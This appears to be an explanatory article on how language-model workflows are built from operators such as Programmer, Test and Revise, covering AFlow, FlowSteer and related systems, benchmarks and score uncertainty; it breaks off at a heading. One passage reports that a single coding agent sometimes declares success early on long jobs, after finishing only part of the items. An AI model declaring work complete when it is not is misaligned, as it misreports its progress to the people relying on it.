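# How language-model workflows are composed from operators, and how test-driven repair loops handle failed attempts

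## Operators, workflows and tests

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. Many systems that use such models divide a task into steps instead of asking for a finished answer in one reply. For example, one call to the model drafts a plan, another writes a program, ordinary software runs the program against tests, and a further call corrects what failed. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and defines a workflow as "an executable organization of multiple steps". Other names for a workflow include pipeline, plan and orchestration graph.

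The steps of a workflow are called operators. Each operator is reusable and has a fixed job and a fixed form of input and output. Most operators are one model call with a ready-made prompt, into which the system copies the task and the output of earlier steps. Some also run code. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that searches for good workflows automatically, also uses the term for ready-made combinations of calls, so a single operator can contain several calls and even a small loop.

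A workflow is a set of operators together with the rules that determine which one runs next and what it receives. A workflow graph represents these as nodes and arrows. In *FlowSteer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the graph as $G = (V, E, \text{attr})$. $V$ is the set of operator nodes, and $E$ is the set of arrows, which show both execution order and data flow. The attr component records each node's operator, settings and prompt.

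The designer of a workflow is the person, search procedure or model that decides what the workflow will be. The executor is the language model that runs the operators once the workflow is set. The designer and executor can be quite different models, and the same workflow can run on a cheap or an expensive executor. A score therefore measures the workflow and executor together, and a result that omits the executor is hard to interpret.

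Yue and colleagues distinguish a workflow's reusable design from its trace, the record of a particular run. This distinction matters once a workflow has branches and loops. For example, a workflow may contain a correction step that never appears in the trace because the first program passed its tests.

### Twelve common operators

The following list comes from *FlowSteer*, in which one model designs workflows for another to run. The list is typical of 2026 and overlaps heavily with the older *AFlow* set.

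| Operator | Receives | Returns | Job | Runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | problem | approach, steps | Sets out a strategy | No |
| Decompose | problem | sub-problems | Splits the problem into independent parts | No |
| Programmer | problem, analysis | code, its output | Writes Python and runs it | Yes |
| Custom | input, context | response | Reasons in plain language | No |
| AnswerGenerate | input | reasoning, answer | Does the same in a fixed output form | No |
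| Test | code, tests | pass or fail, code | Runs unit tests and starts a revision if one fails | Yes |
| Review | solution | verdict, feedback | Criticises the solution | No |
| Verify | answer | verdict, answer | Solves the problem again and compares | No |
| Revise | solution, feedback | revised solution | Corrects the faults in the feedback | No |
| ScEnsemble | several solutions | one of them | Picks the most consistent by majority vote | No |
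| Aggregate | partial answers | combined answer | Merges the results of branches | No |
| Format | solution | final answer | Extracts the answer from the surrounding text | No |

Four of these operators check work, or seem to, using very different evidence. Test executes the program and compares what it returns with an expected value. Review and Verify produce a verdict from the model without executing anything, and an executor that misinterpreted the task while solving it can do so again while reviewing. Programmer runs code, but the *AFlow* version checks only that the program finishes without an error. It makes up to three attempts to get such a program, and accepts one even if its answer is the wrong number.

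The "Sc" in ScEnsemble stands for self-consistency, the idea that an answer which turns up repeatedly is more likely to be right. Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers, but two correct programs rarely match character for character. The *AFlow* code labels the candidates A, B, C and so on, shows them all to the model and asks it for one letter, so the "vote" is also a model's judgement.

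### Sequence, branch and loop

Four control structures are enough to connect operators. In a sequence, each operator runs after the previous one finishes and receives its output. In a parallel branch, several operators run at the same time, either on separate parts of a problem or independently on the same problem, and Aggregate or ScEnsemble then merges the results. In a conditional branch, the next step depends on a result, such as whether a test passed. A loop repeats part of the workflow until a condition holds or the loop reaches a limit.

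Strictly, the graph in *FlowSteer* is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to an earlier node, so loops are awkward to represent. One of the paper's examples instead places two copies of "if Test fails, run Programmer" one after the other. *AFlow* writes workflows as Python code, which can express branches and loops directly with `if` and `for` statements.

In the fourteenth round of its search, *AFlow* found a short workflow that uses a `for` statement to request three programs for the same task. ScEnsemble picks one and Test runs it. The workflow returns the program if it passes. Otherwise, it makes one more model call to attempt a fix and returns the result without testing it again.

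### A small task from start to finish

Consider an invented task, with two tests that the workflow may use:

```
Write a function second_largest(nums) that returns the
second-largest distinct value in a list of integers,
or None if there is no such value.

assert second_largest([4, 1, 3]) == 3
assert second_largest([5, 5, 2]) == 2
```

The workflow is Plan, Programmer, Test, Revise, Test, Format. For clarity, Test here only runs the tests, and Revise does the correcting as a separate step. Plan receives the task and passes this to Programmer:

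```
Approach: sorting.
1. Sort the list in ascending order.
2. Return the next-to-last element.
```

The plan overlooks the word "distinct". Programmer receives the task and the plan, follows the plan faithfully, and passes a program to Test:

```
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

In Python the index `-2` means the second element from the end. For `[4, 1, 3]` the sorted list is `[1, 3, 4]` and the function returns 3, as it should. For `[5, 5, 2]` the sorted list is `[2, 5, 5]`, and the function returns 5. Test passes the program on to Revise together with a failure report:

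```
1 of 2 tests passed.
Failed: second_largest([5, 5, 2])
Expected: 2
Got: 5
```

Revise has the task, the failed program and the report in its prompt. Its output goes back to Test:

```
The list contains 5 twice, so the next-to-last element
is also 5. Removing duplicates first corrects this.

def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]
```

`set` discards repeated values, so the second list shrinks to `[2, 5]` and the function returns 2. Test now passes the following to Format, along with the text from Revise:

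```
2 of 2 tests passed.
```

Format drops the explanation and returns the bare function:

```
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]
```

*FlowSteer* prints a longer log of the same kind for a programming-contest problem. In the log, the first program returns 10 where a test expects 4, the first repair also fails, and the second passes. But tracing the printed code by hand on that input gives 18 for the first program and 4, the expected answer, for the first repair. The log is therefore better read as an illustration of the format than as evidence that repair works.

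### Visible tests, hidden tests and scores

The function that Format returned passes both tests but is still wrong. Given `[7, 7]`, it should return `None`, but it reduces the list to a single value and crashes when it tries to access a second one.

Each `assert` line above is a unit test, which calls one small piece of a program with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected value. The workflow may use the results of visible tests while it runs. Only the evaluator uses hidden tests, and only to score the final answer. A hidden test with `[7, 7]` would show that the function is a false pass, a wrong answer that passes the visible tests.

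In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for scoring code by running it, instead of using the older method of measuring how closely its text resembles a reference solution. Programs that behaved wrongly often had higher resemblance scores than correct ones. Chen and colleagues also pointed to test-driven development, in which programmers turn the requirements into tests before they write any code.

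The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved by the one answer that the system submits. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw $n$ attempts per task, count the $c$ that pass, and average this quantity over all tasks:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all fail. For $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, so a task on which 50 of 200 attempts pass contributes 25 percent.

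With a larger $k$, the score is achievable in practice only if somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Codex-S, a 2021 OpenAI model trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7 percent of the tasks with a single attempt. When it made 100 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 77.5 percent of the tasks, but choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5 percent. Visible tests are attractive in a workflow because they help to choose among attempts.

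A workflow may make ten model calls, or test five programs, and still submit one answer. Its score is then pass@1, as it is for a single call, even though the workflow can use far more compute. Anyone comparing the two has to report how much compute each used.

### The benchmarks

Most of the controlled studies use two collections of short tasks. Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The tests are hidden, but the problem descriptions usually include a few example inputs and outputs.

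*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 Python tasks for entry-level programmers. The median reference solution is five lines long. Each task has three tests, and the standard prompt includes all three.

HumanEval and MBPP have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with about 80 and 35 times as many tests, respectively, according to *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced HumanEval+, found that the added tests caught a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had missed.

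The open tests in MBPP are a problem for research on repair because, as *PaT* (2026) warns, they leak the scoring criteria to any method that selects or refines its answers. *AFlow* limits the problem by giving its Test operator only the first test of each task, but a single test can miss faults. If the workflow above had run only its first test, the original faulty program would have passed and Revise would never have started.

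HumanEval and MBPP are also old and easy for current models. In 2021, the original Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one attempt per task. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best workflow from *AFlow* scores 99.24 percent. That is consistent with 130 correct answers out of 131, the number of tasks left after *AFlow* sets aside a fifth of the benchmark for its search. Such a high score leaves little room for a new method to improve, so the informative results on these two benchmarks come mostly from small or older executors.

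*SWE-bench* (2023) is much closer to real work. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python repositories, and each uses a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and at least one test that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. The system must produce a patch, a set of edits to the existing code. Its resolve rate is the share of issues whose patch applies and passes the official hidden tests.

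Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or misleading tests, so OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted (*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, 2025). *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists SWE-bench Pro among the newer benchmarks with harder and longer tasks.

### Workflows and coding agents

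Many systems that attempt such issues have no fixed chain of operators. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Building effective agents*, calls a system a workflow if its models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and an agent if the model directs its own process and use of tools.

A coding agent has tools to read files, edit them and run programs, and it chooses its next action after each result. Given `second_largest`, it might write the function and test it, as the workflow did. It might also make up a test with `[7, 7]`, or stop without testing, since no rule requires it to test. A workflow's conditional branch also reacts to results, but the designer specified in advance which step follows each result.

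Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended tasks, where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Agents cost more, and their early errors can compound.

Workflows and agents can also be combined. Since May 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has been able to write a workflow for the task at hand as a JavaScript script. Anthropic's documentation describes the difference from an ordinary session as "who holds the plan". The script contains the loops and branches, stores the intermediate results, and determines by fixed rules which step runs next. Each step starts a subagent, a separate agent that has its own prompt and chooses its own actions. One suggested use is a repair loop that runs a checker, fixes what failed, and repeats until the check passes or progress stops.

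Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives a practical reason for using a script to loop over a list of items. On a long job, a single agent sometimes declares success early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. The script starts a subagent for every item. Claude Code also blocks the clock and the random-number generator inside the script, so a relaunched run repeats the same calls.

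## How the order of operators is decided

A person or a program has to decide the order of operators in a workflow such as Plan, Programmer, Test, Revise, and what happens when Test fails. A person can set the order in advance. A search procedure can look for a good order once and reuse it for a family of tasks, such as short Python problems. A trained model can write a new workflow for each query (a single task), or a model can build the workflow one step at a time, checking the results as it goes.

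A designer that chooses the workflow after a query arrives can fit it to that task, but usually has weaker evidence about whether the workflow is good. A search run beforehand can score candidate workflows on sample tasks with known answers. The correct answer to a real query is unknown, so the designer has to rely on its training and on the results of the first steps.

| Designer | When it settles the order | Evidence it has at that point |
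|---|---|---|
| Person | Before any task arrives | Experience and trial runs |
| Search procedure | Once per family of tasks | Scores on sample tasks with known answers |
| Model that writes the whole workflow | When the query arrives | The query, and what it learned in training |
| Model that builds step by step | During work on the query | The query, its training and the results so far |

### A person, in advance

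Building a workflow still relies heavily on people dragging operators into place on a screen or writing rules, according to *FlowSteer*. Some hand-made designs have become standard baselines, and *AFlow* uses several of them for comparison. Self-consistency takes a vote over five answers. Self-Refine has the executor criticise and rewrite its own answer for up to three rounds. MedPrompt, which comes from research on medical questions, collects three answers and takes five votes on them.

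People chose those numbers, which stay the same whether the question is easy or hard. A fixed design is easy to inspect and needs no search, but adapting it to a new domain takes work, often requiring new prompts and sometimes a new order. Some tools automate part of this work by keeping the structure a person designed and having a model rewrite the prompts inside it.

### AFlow: one search per family of tasks

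AFlow chooses the order of operators automatically, but people supply the list of operators it can use. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed the workflows and models such as GPT-4o-mini executed them. Each search produces one workflow, which then handles every test task in that benchmark.

Since AFlow writes workflows as Python code, the order of the lines sets the order of the operators. In principle, a search could also vary the model, the temperature (how random the replies are) and the output format of every call. AFlow holds those fixed and changes only the prompts, the operators and the code that connects them. For a family of tasks $T$ and a scoring function $G$, the aim is to find the workflow with the highest score:

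$$W^* = \arg\max_W G(W, T)$$

There are too many possible programs to try them all, so AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. Game-playing programs use this method to focus on promising moves without dropping the others entirely. In AFlow, each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch from it leads to an edited copy.

Before the search, AFlow sets aside 20 percent of the benchmark for validation and keeps 80 percent for the final test. It runs a blank starting workflow five times on the validation tasks, and keeps the tasks on which the scores vary most. Then it repeats four steps:

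1. AFlow selects a parent, either one of the three best workflows so far or the blank one.
2. The designer receives the parent's code and prompts, the edits already tried on it and their effects, and logs of predictions beside the expected outputs. It makes a single modification.
3. The executor runs the new workflow five times on the validation tasks, and AFlow averages the scores.
4. AFlow records the edit, the score and whether the score beat the parent's. It attaches the record to the parent, so the designer will have it if the search returns there.

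AFlow stops searching after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best three workflows have not improved for five rounds. It keeps the workflow with the highest average validation score.

The selection in step 1 is random but weighted. With $n$ candidates, where candidate $i$ has score $s_i$ and the best has $s_{\max}$, the probability of choosing $i$ is

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

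The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second gives candidates with higher scores a better chance. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly scores count.

The selection formula can be applied to scores from a log that Zhang and colleagues print for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. After 14 rounds, the best three workflows had scores of 55.1, 53.8 and 53.1 percent, and the blank workflow had 48.7 percent. With the values in the main text, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, their chances of selection are about 43, 27, 22 and 8 percent. The appendix swaps the two values, which gives 32, 27, 25 and 16 percent. Both calculations treat scores as percentages. If the formula uses fractions between 0 and 1, as in the log, all four chances are close to 25 percent and the search hardly favours good workflows. In the logged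 run, round 15 continued from the third-placed workflow.

### What the search found, and how firmly

The MATH log also records how the winning workflow grew. In round 2, the designer added Programmer, and the score rose from 48.7 to 52.4. In round 3, it added ScEnsemble, and the score reached 52.8. In round 5, it added a call that writes a detailed step-by-step solution, and the score reached 55.1. None of the later edits to that workflow improved it.

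Some of these steps are very small. The printed scores are all multiples of 1/595, which fits 119 problems run five times each. If so, the improvement from round 2 to round 3 is two more correct answers out of 595. The designer made the ScEnsemble edit to the round 2 workflow three times, with nearly the same description each time, and the resulting workflows scored 52.8, 52.4 and 47.2. A description such as "add ScEnsemble" therefore doesn't determine what the new code does or how well it works. Three other edits scored zero, most likely because the code crashed.

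At least one of Zhang and colleagues' explanations of the edits also conflicts with the log. They attribute the poor result of round 8, 43.4 percent, to the removal of Programmer. According to the log, though, round 8 started from the blank workflow, which did not include Programmer, and the edit added ScEnsemble.

The highest of 20 noisy averages tends to overstate how well the chosen workflow performs, which is why AFlow needs the separate test tasks. The search is still a reasonable way to find a workflow that scores well, but it is less useful for learning why a particular order works.

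AFlow's search is also guided by the designer's prompt, which recommends reviewing, revising, loops, conditional statements, and ensembles that generate several answers and vote. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the ready-made operators and ran the search on school mathematics problems. The designer produced a workflow that solves each problem in three ways and then compares the solutions. The prompt had explicitly described this pattern, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an ensemble that AFlow developed independently. The search's contribution was evidence that the pattern helped on those problems.

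*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that an AFlow search with 20 rounds and five validation runs per round cost about 44 US dollars. This is a one-off cost, so the cost per task falls as the workflow handles more tasks.

### ADAS and the memory of a search

Hu, Lu and Clune searched over agent designs written as code in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024). In their method, a "meta agent" writes a new agent, evaluates it and adds it to an archive. The meta agent is then given the archive and told to create something interestingly new. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes this family of methods as a loop that selects some context from the archive, samples a design, evaluates it and stores it with its score.

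ADAS differs from AFlow mainly in what the designer model's prompt contains. According to Zhang and colleagues, ADAS supplies every complete workflow from the history, marked only with its position and score, and as the history grows, the model struggles to tell which changes helped. AFlow supplies one parent workflow and the record of edits to it. Zhang and colleagues developed AFlow as a rival to ADAS, but their explanation is plausible because a list of edits and their effects is much shorter than a list of whole programs. The goals also differ somewhat, since the model is explicitly told to seek novelty in ADAS and a higher score in AFlow.

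*FlowScout* (2026) uses another kind of memory, records of how earlier tasks were solved, to guide its search for a graph of model and tool calls.

### A²Flow: discovering the operators as well

All of AFlow's workflows use operators that people wrote, such as Test and ScEnsemble. These may not suit a household robot or a text-based game. *A²Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extracts operators from worked examples in three stages before it searches for an order.

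In the first stage, a model turns each expert example into a small program made of basic blocks. Each block has one input and one output, with no jumps or branches inside it. The blocks from all the examples form a long list of operators, which are specific to their examples and often overlap.

In the second stage, the model groups blocks that do similar work and replaces each group with a more general operator. For example, two blocks that check answers to different arithmetic problems might become one checking operator.

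The third stage makes the operators more abstract. On each of six independent paths, the model drafts a set of operators and then refines it twice, using the earlier drafts as context. Some randomness makes the paths differ. A final call merges the six results into a compact set, with operators such as "execute" and "verify". Throughout the extraction, a Python interpreter checks that the code runs, and the model tries again if there is an error.

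Zhao and colleagues then run an AFlow-style search with the new operators. They also change what each operator receives. In their account of AFlow, an operator gets the output of the one before it. In A²Flow, operator $k$ gets a memory of all earlier outputs:

$$o_k = f_k(\text{input}_k, P_k, \mathcal{M}_{k-1}), \qquad \mathcal{M}_k = \mathcal{M}_{k-1} \cup \{o_k\}$$

Here $P_k$ is the operator's prompt and $\mathcal{M}_{k-1}$ is the memory before it runs. With this change, the order determines how much information each operator can use, but no longer limits it to the output of the operator before it.

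A²Flow shifts the human work to supplying expert examples and writing extraction prompts. It draws the examples for the operators from the same 20 percent of the data that it uses to score workflows, so the operators may suit those tasks unusually well. Only tests on the remaining 80 percent can show whether they suit other tasks.

### A new workflow for every query

A single workflow for a whole benchmark handles trivial and hard problems the same way. Generating a workflow for each query avoids this, and *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* lists *ScoreFlow* (2025) among the systems that train a model to do so.

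ScoreFlow trains its designer with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each training query, the designer writes several workflows, an executor runs them, and an evaluator scores the answers. Training then makes the designer more likely to write the better workflow of each pair and less likely to write the worse one. Pairs with larger score differences count for more. After training, the designer writes a workflow directly from the query, without search.

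This kind of designer fixes the whole workflow before any of it runs, so if it leaves out a check or connects two operators wrongly, the error stays in. It also can't score the workflow against a known answer, so the workflow's quality depends on how closely the new query resembles the training queries.

*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) presents MaAS, a system that falls between searching once for a workflow and writing one freely. MaAS learns a probability distribution over operators, whereas AFlow keeps a single program. For each query, a small controller network samples a workflow layer by layer, choosing operators based on the query and the layers already chosen. Sampling ends at a maximum depth, or earlier if the controller draws an exit operator, so an easy query can get a short workflow. During training, MaAS runs each sampled workflow, adjusts the distribution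 according to the result, and has a model suggest changes to the operators.

Search can also happen after the query arrives. *HierFlow* (2026) divides a task into subtasks and runs a light tree search for each one. The search starts from a direct attempt at the subtask, tries variations, and keeps the highest-scoring piece of workflow that runs. The search also sends a signal to the upper level, which can then revise the subtasks. This fits each workflow closely to its task, but every new query requires a new search.

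### FlowSteer: one edit at a time

In FlowSteer, from February 2026, the designer gets feedback on the workflow while building it. The designer, which Zhang and colleagues call Flow-Director, is a trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The executor is a different and usually stronger model. It was GPT-OSS-120B during most of the training and GPT-4o-mini in the main tests. Software called the Workflow Canvas connects the two. It holds the workflow graph, checks each edit, runs operators and returns feedback.

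The designer makes exactly one edit per turn. It has eight actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add | Puts in a new operator |
| Delete | Removes an operator |
| Modify | Changes an operator to a different type |
| Set prompt | Writes the instructions for an operator |
| Parallel | Adds branches that run side by side |
| Conditional | Adds a branch that depends on a result |
| Loop | Adds a repeated part |
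| Finish | Ends the construction |

After the model adds an operator, the canvas accepts only a prompt for that operator as the next edit. Zhang and colleagues separate choosing an operator from writing its prompt because a small model performs better when it makes one decision at a time. A simple sequence therefore takes two turns per operator and one turn to finish, within a limit of 20 turns.

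One example is a competition problem about coins worth 1, 10 and 25 cents. A greedy method always takes the largest coin that fits, and the task is to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which this method uses the fewest coins possible. In the first two turns, the designer adds Plan and writes its prompt, and the canvas returns a strategy. The designer then adds Programmer, whose code computes 610. It could stop there, but it adds Verify, which confirms 610, and Format, which returns only the number. It finishes in the ninth turn.

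This is close to how a coding agent works, since each decision follows a result. But Flow-Director can only edit the graph or finish, so every answer has to come from the executor. Zhang and colleagues compare this with Workflow-R1, where the same trained model can either call an operator or answer directly. When they reproduced Workflow-R1, the model tended to answer too early on complex tasks. Flow-Director also leaves an explicit graph that a person can inspect.

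The designer can in principle adapt to a new executor without retraining, because its feedback comes from the executor in use. If a weak executor returns a muddled plan, the designer can respond in its next edit. A finished AFlow workflow can respond to such a plan only through the branches already written into it.

Each query requires a little design work. On HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 7.1 turns, with about 3 seconds spent designing the workflow and 7.5 running it. On APPS, a collection of harder programming problems, the average was 15.6 turns, with 9 seconds spent designing and 28 running. Design took less time than execution on both, but there is no one-off search whose time could be spread across later queries.

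### What FlowSteer's reward pays for

Flow-Director learns by reinforcement learning. It builds many workflows for training tasks, each receives a number called the reward, and training makes the choices behind high rewards more likely. The executor doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = -1 + S + [S = 1] \times A$$

$S$ scores the structure of the workflow between 0 and 1, and $A$ scores the answer. The bracket equals 1 if $S$ is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise, so the answer counts only when the structure earns full marks. According to the appendix, $S$ combines four checks:

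- The workflow contains at least one of Test, Review and Verify.
- Format is the last step.
- There are at least three distinct operators.
- There is at least one parallel branch, conditional branch or loop.

The small task from the previous section can supply two cases. Suppose first that the designer builds Plan, Programmer, Test, Revise, Test, Format as a plain sequence, and that the final function is entirely correct. The workflow passes three checks and fails the one for control structures. The appendix doesn't give the weights, but if each check is worth a quarter, then $S = 0.75$ and

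$$R = -1 + 0.75 + 0 \times 1 = -0.25$$

Now suppose that the designer puts Revise inside a conditional branch, to run only if Test fails, but that the final function crashes on `[7, 7]`. If a wrong answer scores 0, then $S = 1$, $A = 0$ and

$$R = -1 + 1 + 1 \times 0 = 0$$

The wrong answer gets a higher reward than the right one because any workflow that misses a check has a negative reward. Other weights would change the $-0.25$ but not this ranking. A correct answer with the full structure gets a reward of 1, assuming correct answers score 1.

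The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), strengthens this effect early in training because it compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. In a group with rewards of $-0.5$, $-0.5$, $-0.25$ and $0$, the average is about $-0.31$, so the attempt with a reward of $0$, which has the approved structure but the wrong answer, is reinforced most. Once most attempts have the full structure, the differences in reward come mainly from correctness.

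Zhang and colleagues sensibly reward more than answers, because a designer rewarded for answers alone may learn to finish at once with a trivial workflow, which works on easy tasks and teaches it nothing about building larger ones. However, the reward also limits what readers can conclude from the finished workflows. If they contain Verify and end with Format, that is partly because the designer was rewarded for those steps.

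The designer's prompt and the canvas reinforce this. The prompt suggests the order plan, solve, verify, format, and includes an instruction to always add Format before finishing. The canvas accepts "finish" only if the workflow has a minimum number of operators and a checking step, and on some tasks a control structure too. In the printed examples, the canvas's feedback also names a next step, such as adding Test after Programmer has written code.

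The designer still decides which check to use, where to put it, how many branches to create and what each prompt contains. Zhang and colleagues also trained one version without the control-structure check and another without the structural reward. They report both versions' scores, but it would be more useful here to know how often the second version still adds a checking step. Removing the checking operators from the library lowered the scores, which is some separate evidence that checking steps are useful.

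None of the four example workflows in the appendix passes all four checks, though all contain a checking operator. The coin workflow and one for a simple factual question have no control structure. A workflow for a question that draws on several passages ends with Aggregate, and one for a programming contest has no Format step. All four reach the expected answer, but each would have earned a negative reward in training. Zhang and colleagues cite the factual question as a sign that the trained designer doesn't follow a template. That is a fair reading, since no reward applies after training.

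### Who decides at a branch

A designer can write a rule such as "if this fails, run Revise", but the workflow still needs a way to determine, during the run, whether it failed. This is usually a test result, a model's judgment, or a classifier that takes only the query as input.

The simplest way to choose the next operator is to branch on a test result, as AFlow's workflow for MBPP does. The rule is mechanical, so the choice is only as good as the tests that are run. Zhang and colleagues print another version in which a model first writes three to five additional tests. The workflow adds these to the problem description, but the part of the Test operator that runs code receives only the program and the function's name. As printed, this version never runs the new tests, so they can't affect the branch and can only inform a later repair as text in the prompt.

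FlowSteer does not clearly separate designing a branch from taking it. In the programming-contest example from Zhang and colleagues, Test fails, the canvas returns a suggestion to add the branch "if Test fails, run Programmer", and the designer adds it. The outcome of the condition is already known by then, so for this query the branch does little more than a plain Programmer step would, although it counts as a control structure.

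A model's verdict can replace a test run in deciding which operator comes next. *QualityFlow* (2025) describes a programming workflow with operators that generate code, design tests and debug. A model called the quality checker decides which of them runs next. It works through the program on a test input without running it, predicts the result and judges whether it matches the expected value. If the checker accepts the program, the workflow submits it immediately. Otherwise, the workflow continues to testing and debugging, where later verdicts can trigger a clarification of the problem statement or a return to an earlier program.

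Given the faulty `second_largest` and the test on `[5, 5, 2]`, such a checker should predict 5 and reject the program. If it mistakenly dropped the duplicate 5 and sorted the list to `[2, 5]`, it would predict 2 and accept the program. Wrongly accepting a program ends the work too soon, while wrongly rejecting a correct one sends it into debugging, where a "repair" may break it. QualityFlow's option to go back to an earlier program guards against the second error.

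A verdict can be used where no test exists, as with an essay or a plan, but it can seem better supported than it is. In FlowSteer's coin example, the designer's prompt gives Verify the answer, 610, and requests an independent check. Verify works through five amounts without running code, and for 100 cents it lists ten 10-cent coins as the optimum when four 25-cent coins are enough. Its output then states, with high confidence, that an independent recalculation confirms 610. The answer is correct, but a branch that relied on this verdict would have been based on little evidence.

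A classifier decides the order before any attempt is made. It reads the query, assigns it to a category and sends it down the matching path. Anthropic's guide for engineers calls this routing and suggests uses such as sending easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a stronger model. A classifier can also select a complete workflow from a library, based on which past tasks the query resembles. It adds one short call and can save many others, but it has to judge difficulty from the wording alone. The task `second_largest` looks easy, so a classifier might well send it to a single model call with no test. The model could then miss the word "distinct" just as easily, and no later step would catch the mistake.

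## Whether automatically composed workflows do better

Automatically composed workflows usually score higher than a single model call, but they also use much more compute. Zhang and colleagues made one of the broader comparisons, testing FlowSteer on twelve datasets. They drew a fixed sample of 128 problems from each, except for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. The executor was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The two most relevant baselines are a single GPT-4o-mini call without a workflow and a workflow found by AFlow. The scores below are percentages of problems solved.

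| Benchmark | Single call | AFlow | FlowSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 64.84 | 83.20 | 84.38 |
| HumanEval | 82.81 | 90.62 | 92.96 |
| MATH | 60.94 | 70.31 | 81.25 |

### Which gaps exceed sampling error

A different sample of 128 problems would have given somewhat different scores. If two methods solve shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the sample, the 95 percent margin of error for the gap between them is about

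$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{128}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{128}}$$

Applied to the scores above, the formula gives these gaps and margins, in percentage points:

| Gap | MBPP | HumanEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow over single call | 18.4 ± 10.5 | 7.8 ± 8.3 | 9.4 ± 11.6 |
| FlowSteer over single call | 19.5 ± 10.4 | 10.2 ± 7.9 | 20.3 ± 10.8 |
| FlowSteer over AFlow | 1.2 ± 9.0 | 2.3 ± 6.7 | 10.9 ± 10.4 |

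FlowSteer beats the single call by more than the margin on all three benchmarks. AFlow beats the single call by more than the margin only on MBPP. FlowSteer beats AFlow by more than the margin only on MATH, where it barely exceeds it.

The formula is a little too strict because it assumes separate samples, whereas all the methods attempted the same problems. But the HumanEval scores of FlowSteer and AFlow correspond to 119 and 116 solved problems. Even if FlowSteer solved everything AFlow did and three more, a three-to-none split between equally good methods would happen by chance about one time in four.

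The evidence that FlowSteer outperforms AFlow is stronger across the whole set of twelve datasets. FlowSteer scores higher than AFlow on every one, and its average is 72.4, compared with 65.9 for AFlow and 58.3 for the single call. The 6.5-point gap between FlowSteer and AFlow has a margin of error of about 3 points.

But two details of the set-up probably favour FlowSteer. Its training data included 164 samples from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Unless some problems were repeated, FlowSteer trained on every HumanEval problem in the test. Zhang and colleagues also list GPT-4o-mini as AFlow's only model, whereas AFlow's developers used the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to design workflows.

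Two of the programming datasets, APPS and DS-1000, were not in the training data. On APPS, the single call scored 40.62, AFlow 42.97 and FlowSteer 49.21. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, they scored 45.31, 53.91 and 58.59 respectively. FlowSteer's lead over the single call exceeds the margin on DS-1000 but not on APPS.

### The single call had a smaller budget

The single call produced one reply of at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). FlowSteer averaged 9.6 calls per problem on MBPP, 9.8 on HumanEval, 13.6 on MATH and 28.3 on APPS. It averaged 7,096 tokens per problem on the mathematics datasets.

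The budgets were therefore far from equal, so FlowSteer's lead over the single call reflects both composition and extra compute. With ten calls, a much simpler system could generate ten programs, run the visible tests on each, and submit one that passes. The token limit may also have hurt the single call on hard mathematics, since a long solution can run out of tokens before reaching an answer, while each step of a workflow starts with a new allowance.

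Extra compute can't be the whole explanation, because some workflows used more of it and did worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that ran the same fixed graph on every problem and another that wrote each workflow in one go. Both used around 10,000 tokens per mathematics problem, more than the full system. On MATH, the fixed graph scored 70.31 and the other version 75.00, compared with 81.25 for the full system. On MBPP, the fixed graph scored 60.94, slightly below a single call.

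AFlow's workflow is also fixed, yet it scored 83.20 on the same MBPP problems. That is 22 points above the other fixed workflow and about one point away from FlowSteer, so on MBPP, finding a good workflow mattered much more than adapting it to each problem.

### FlowSteer without its parts

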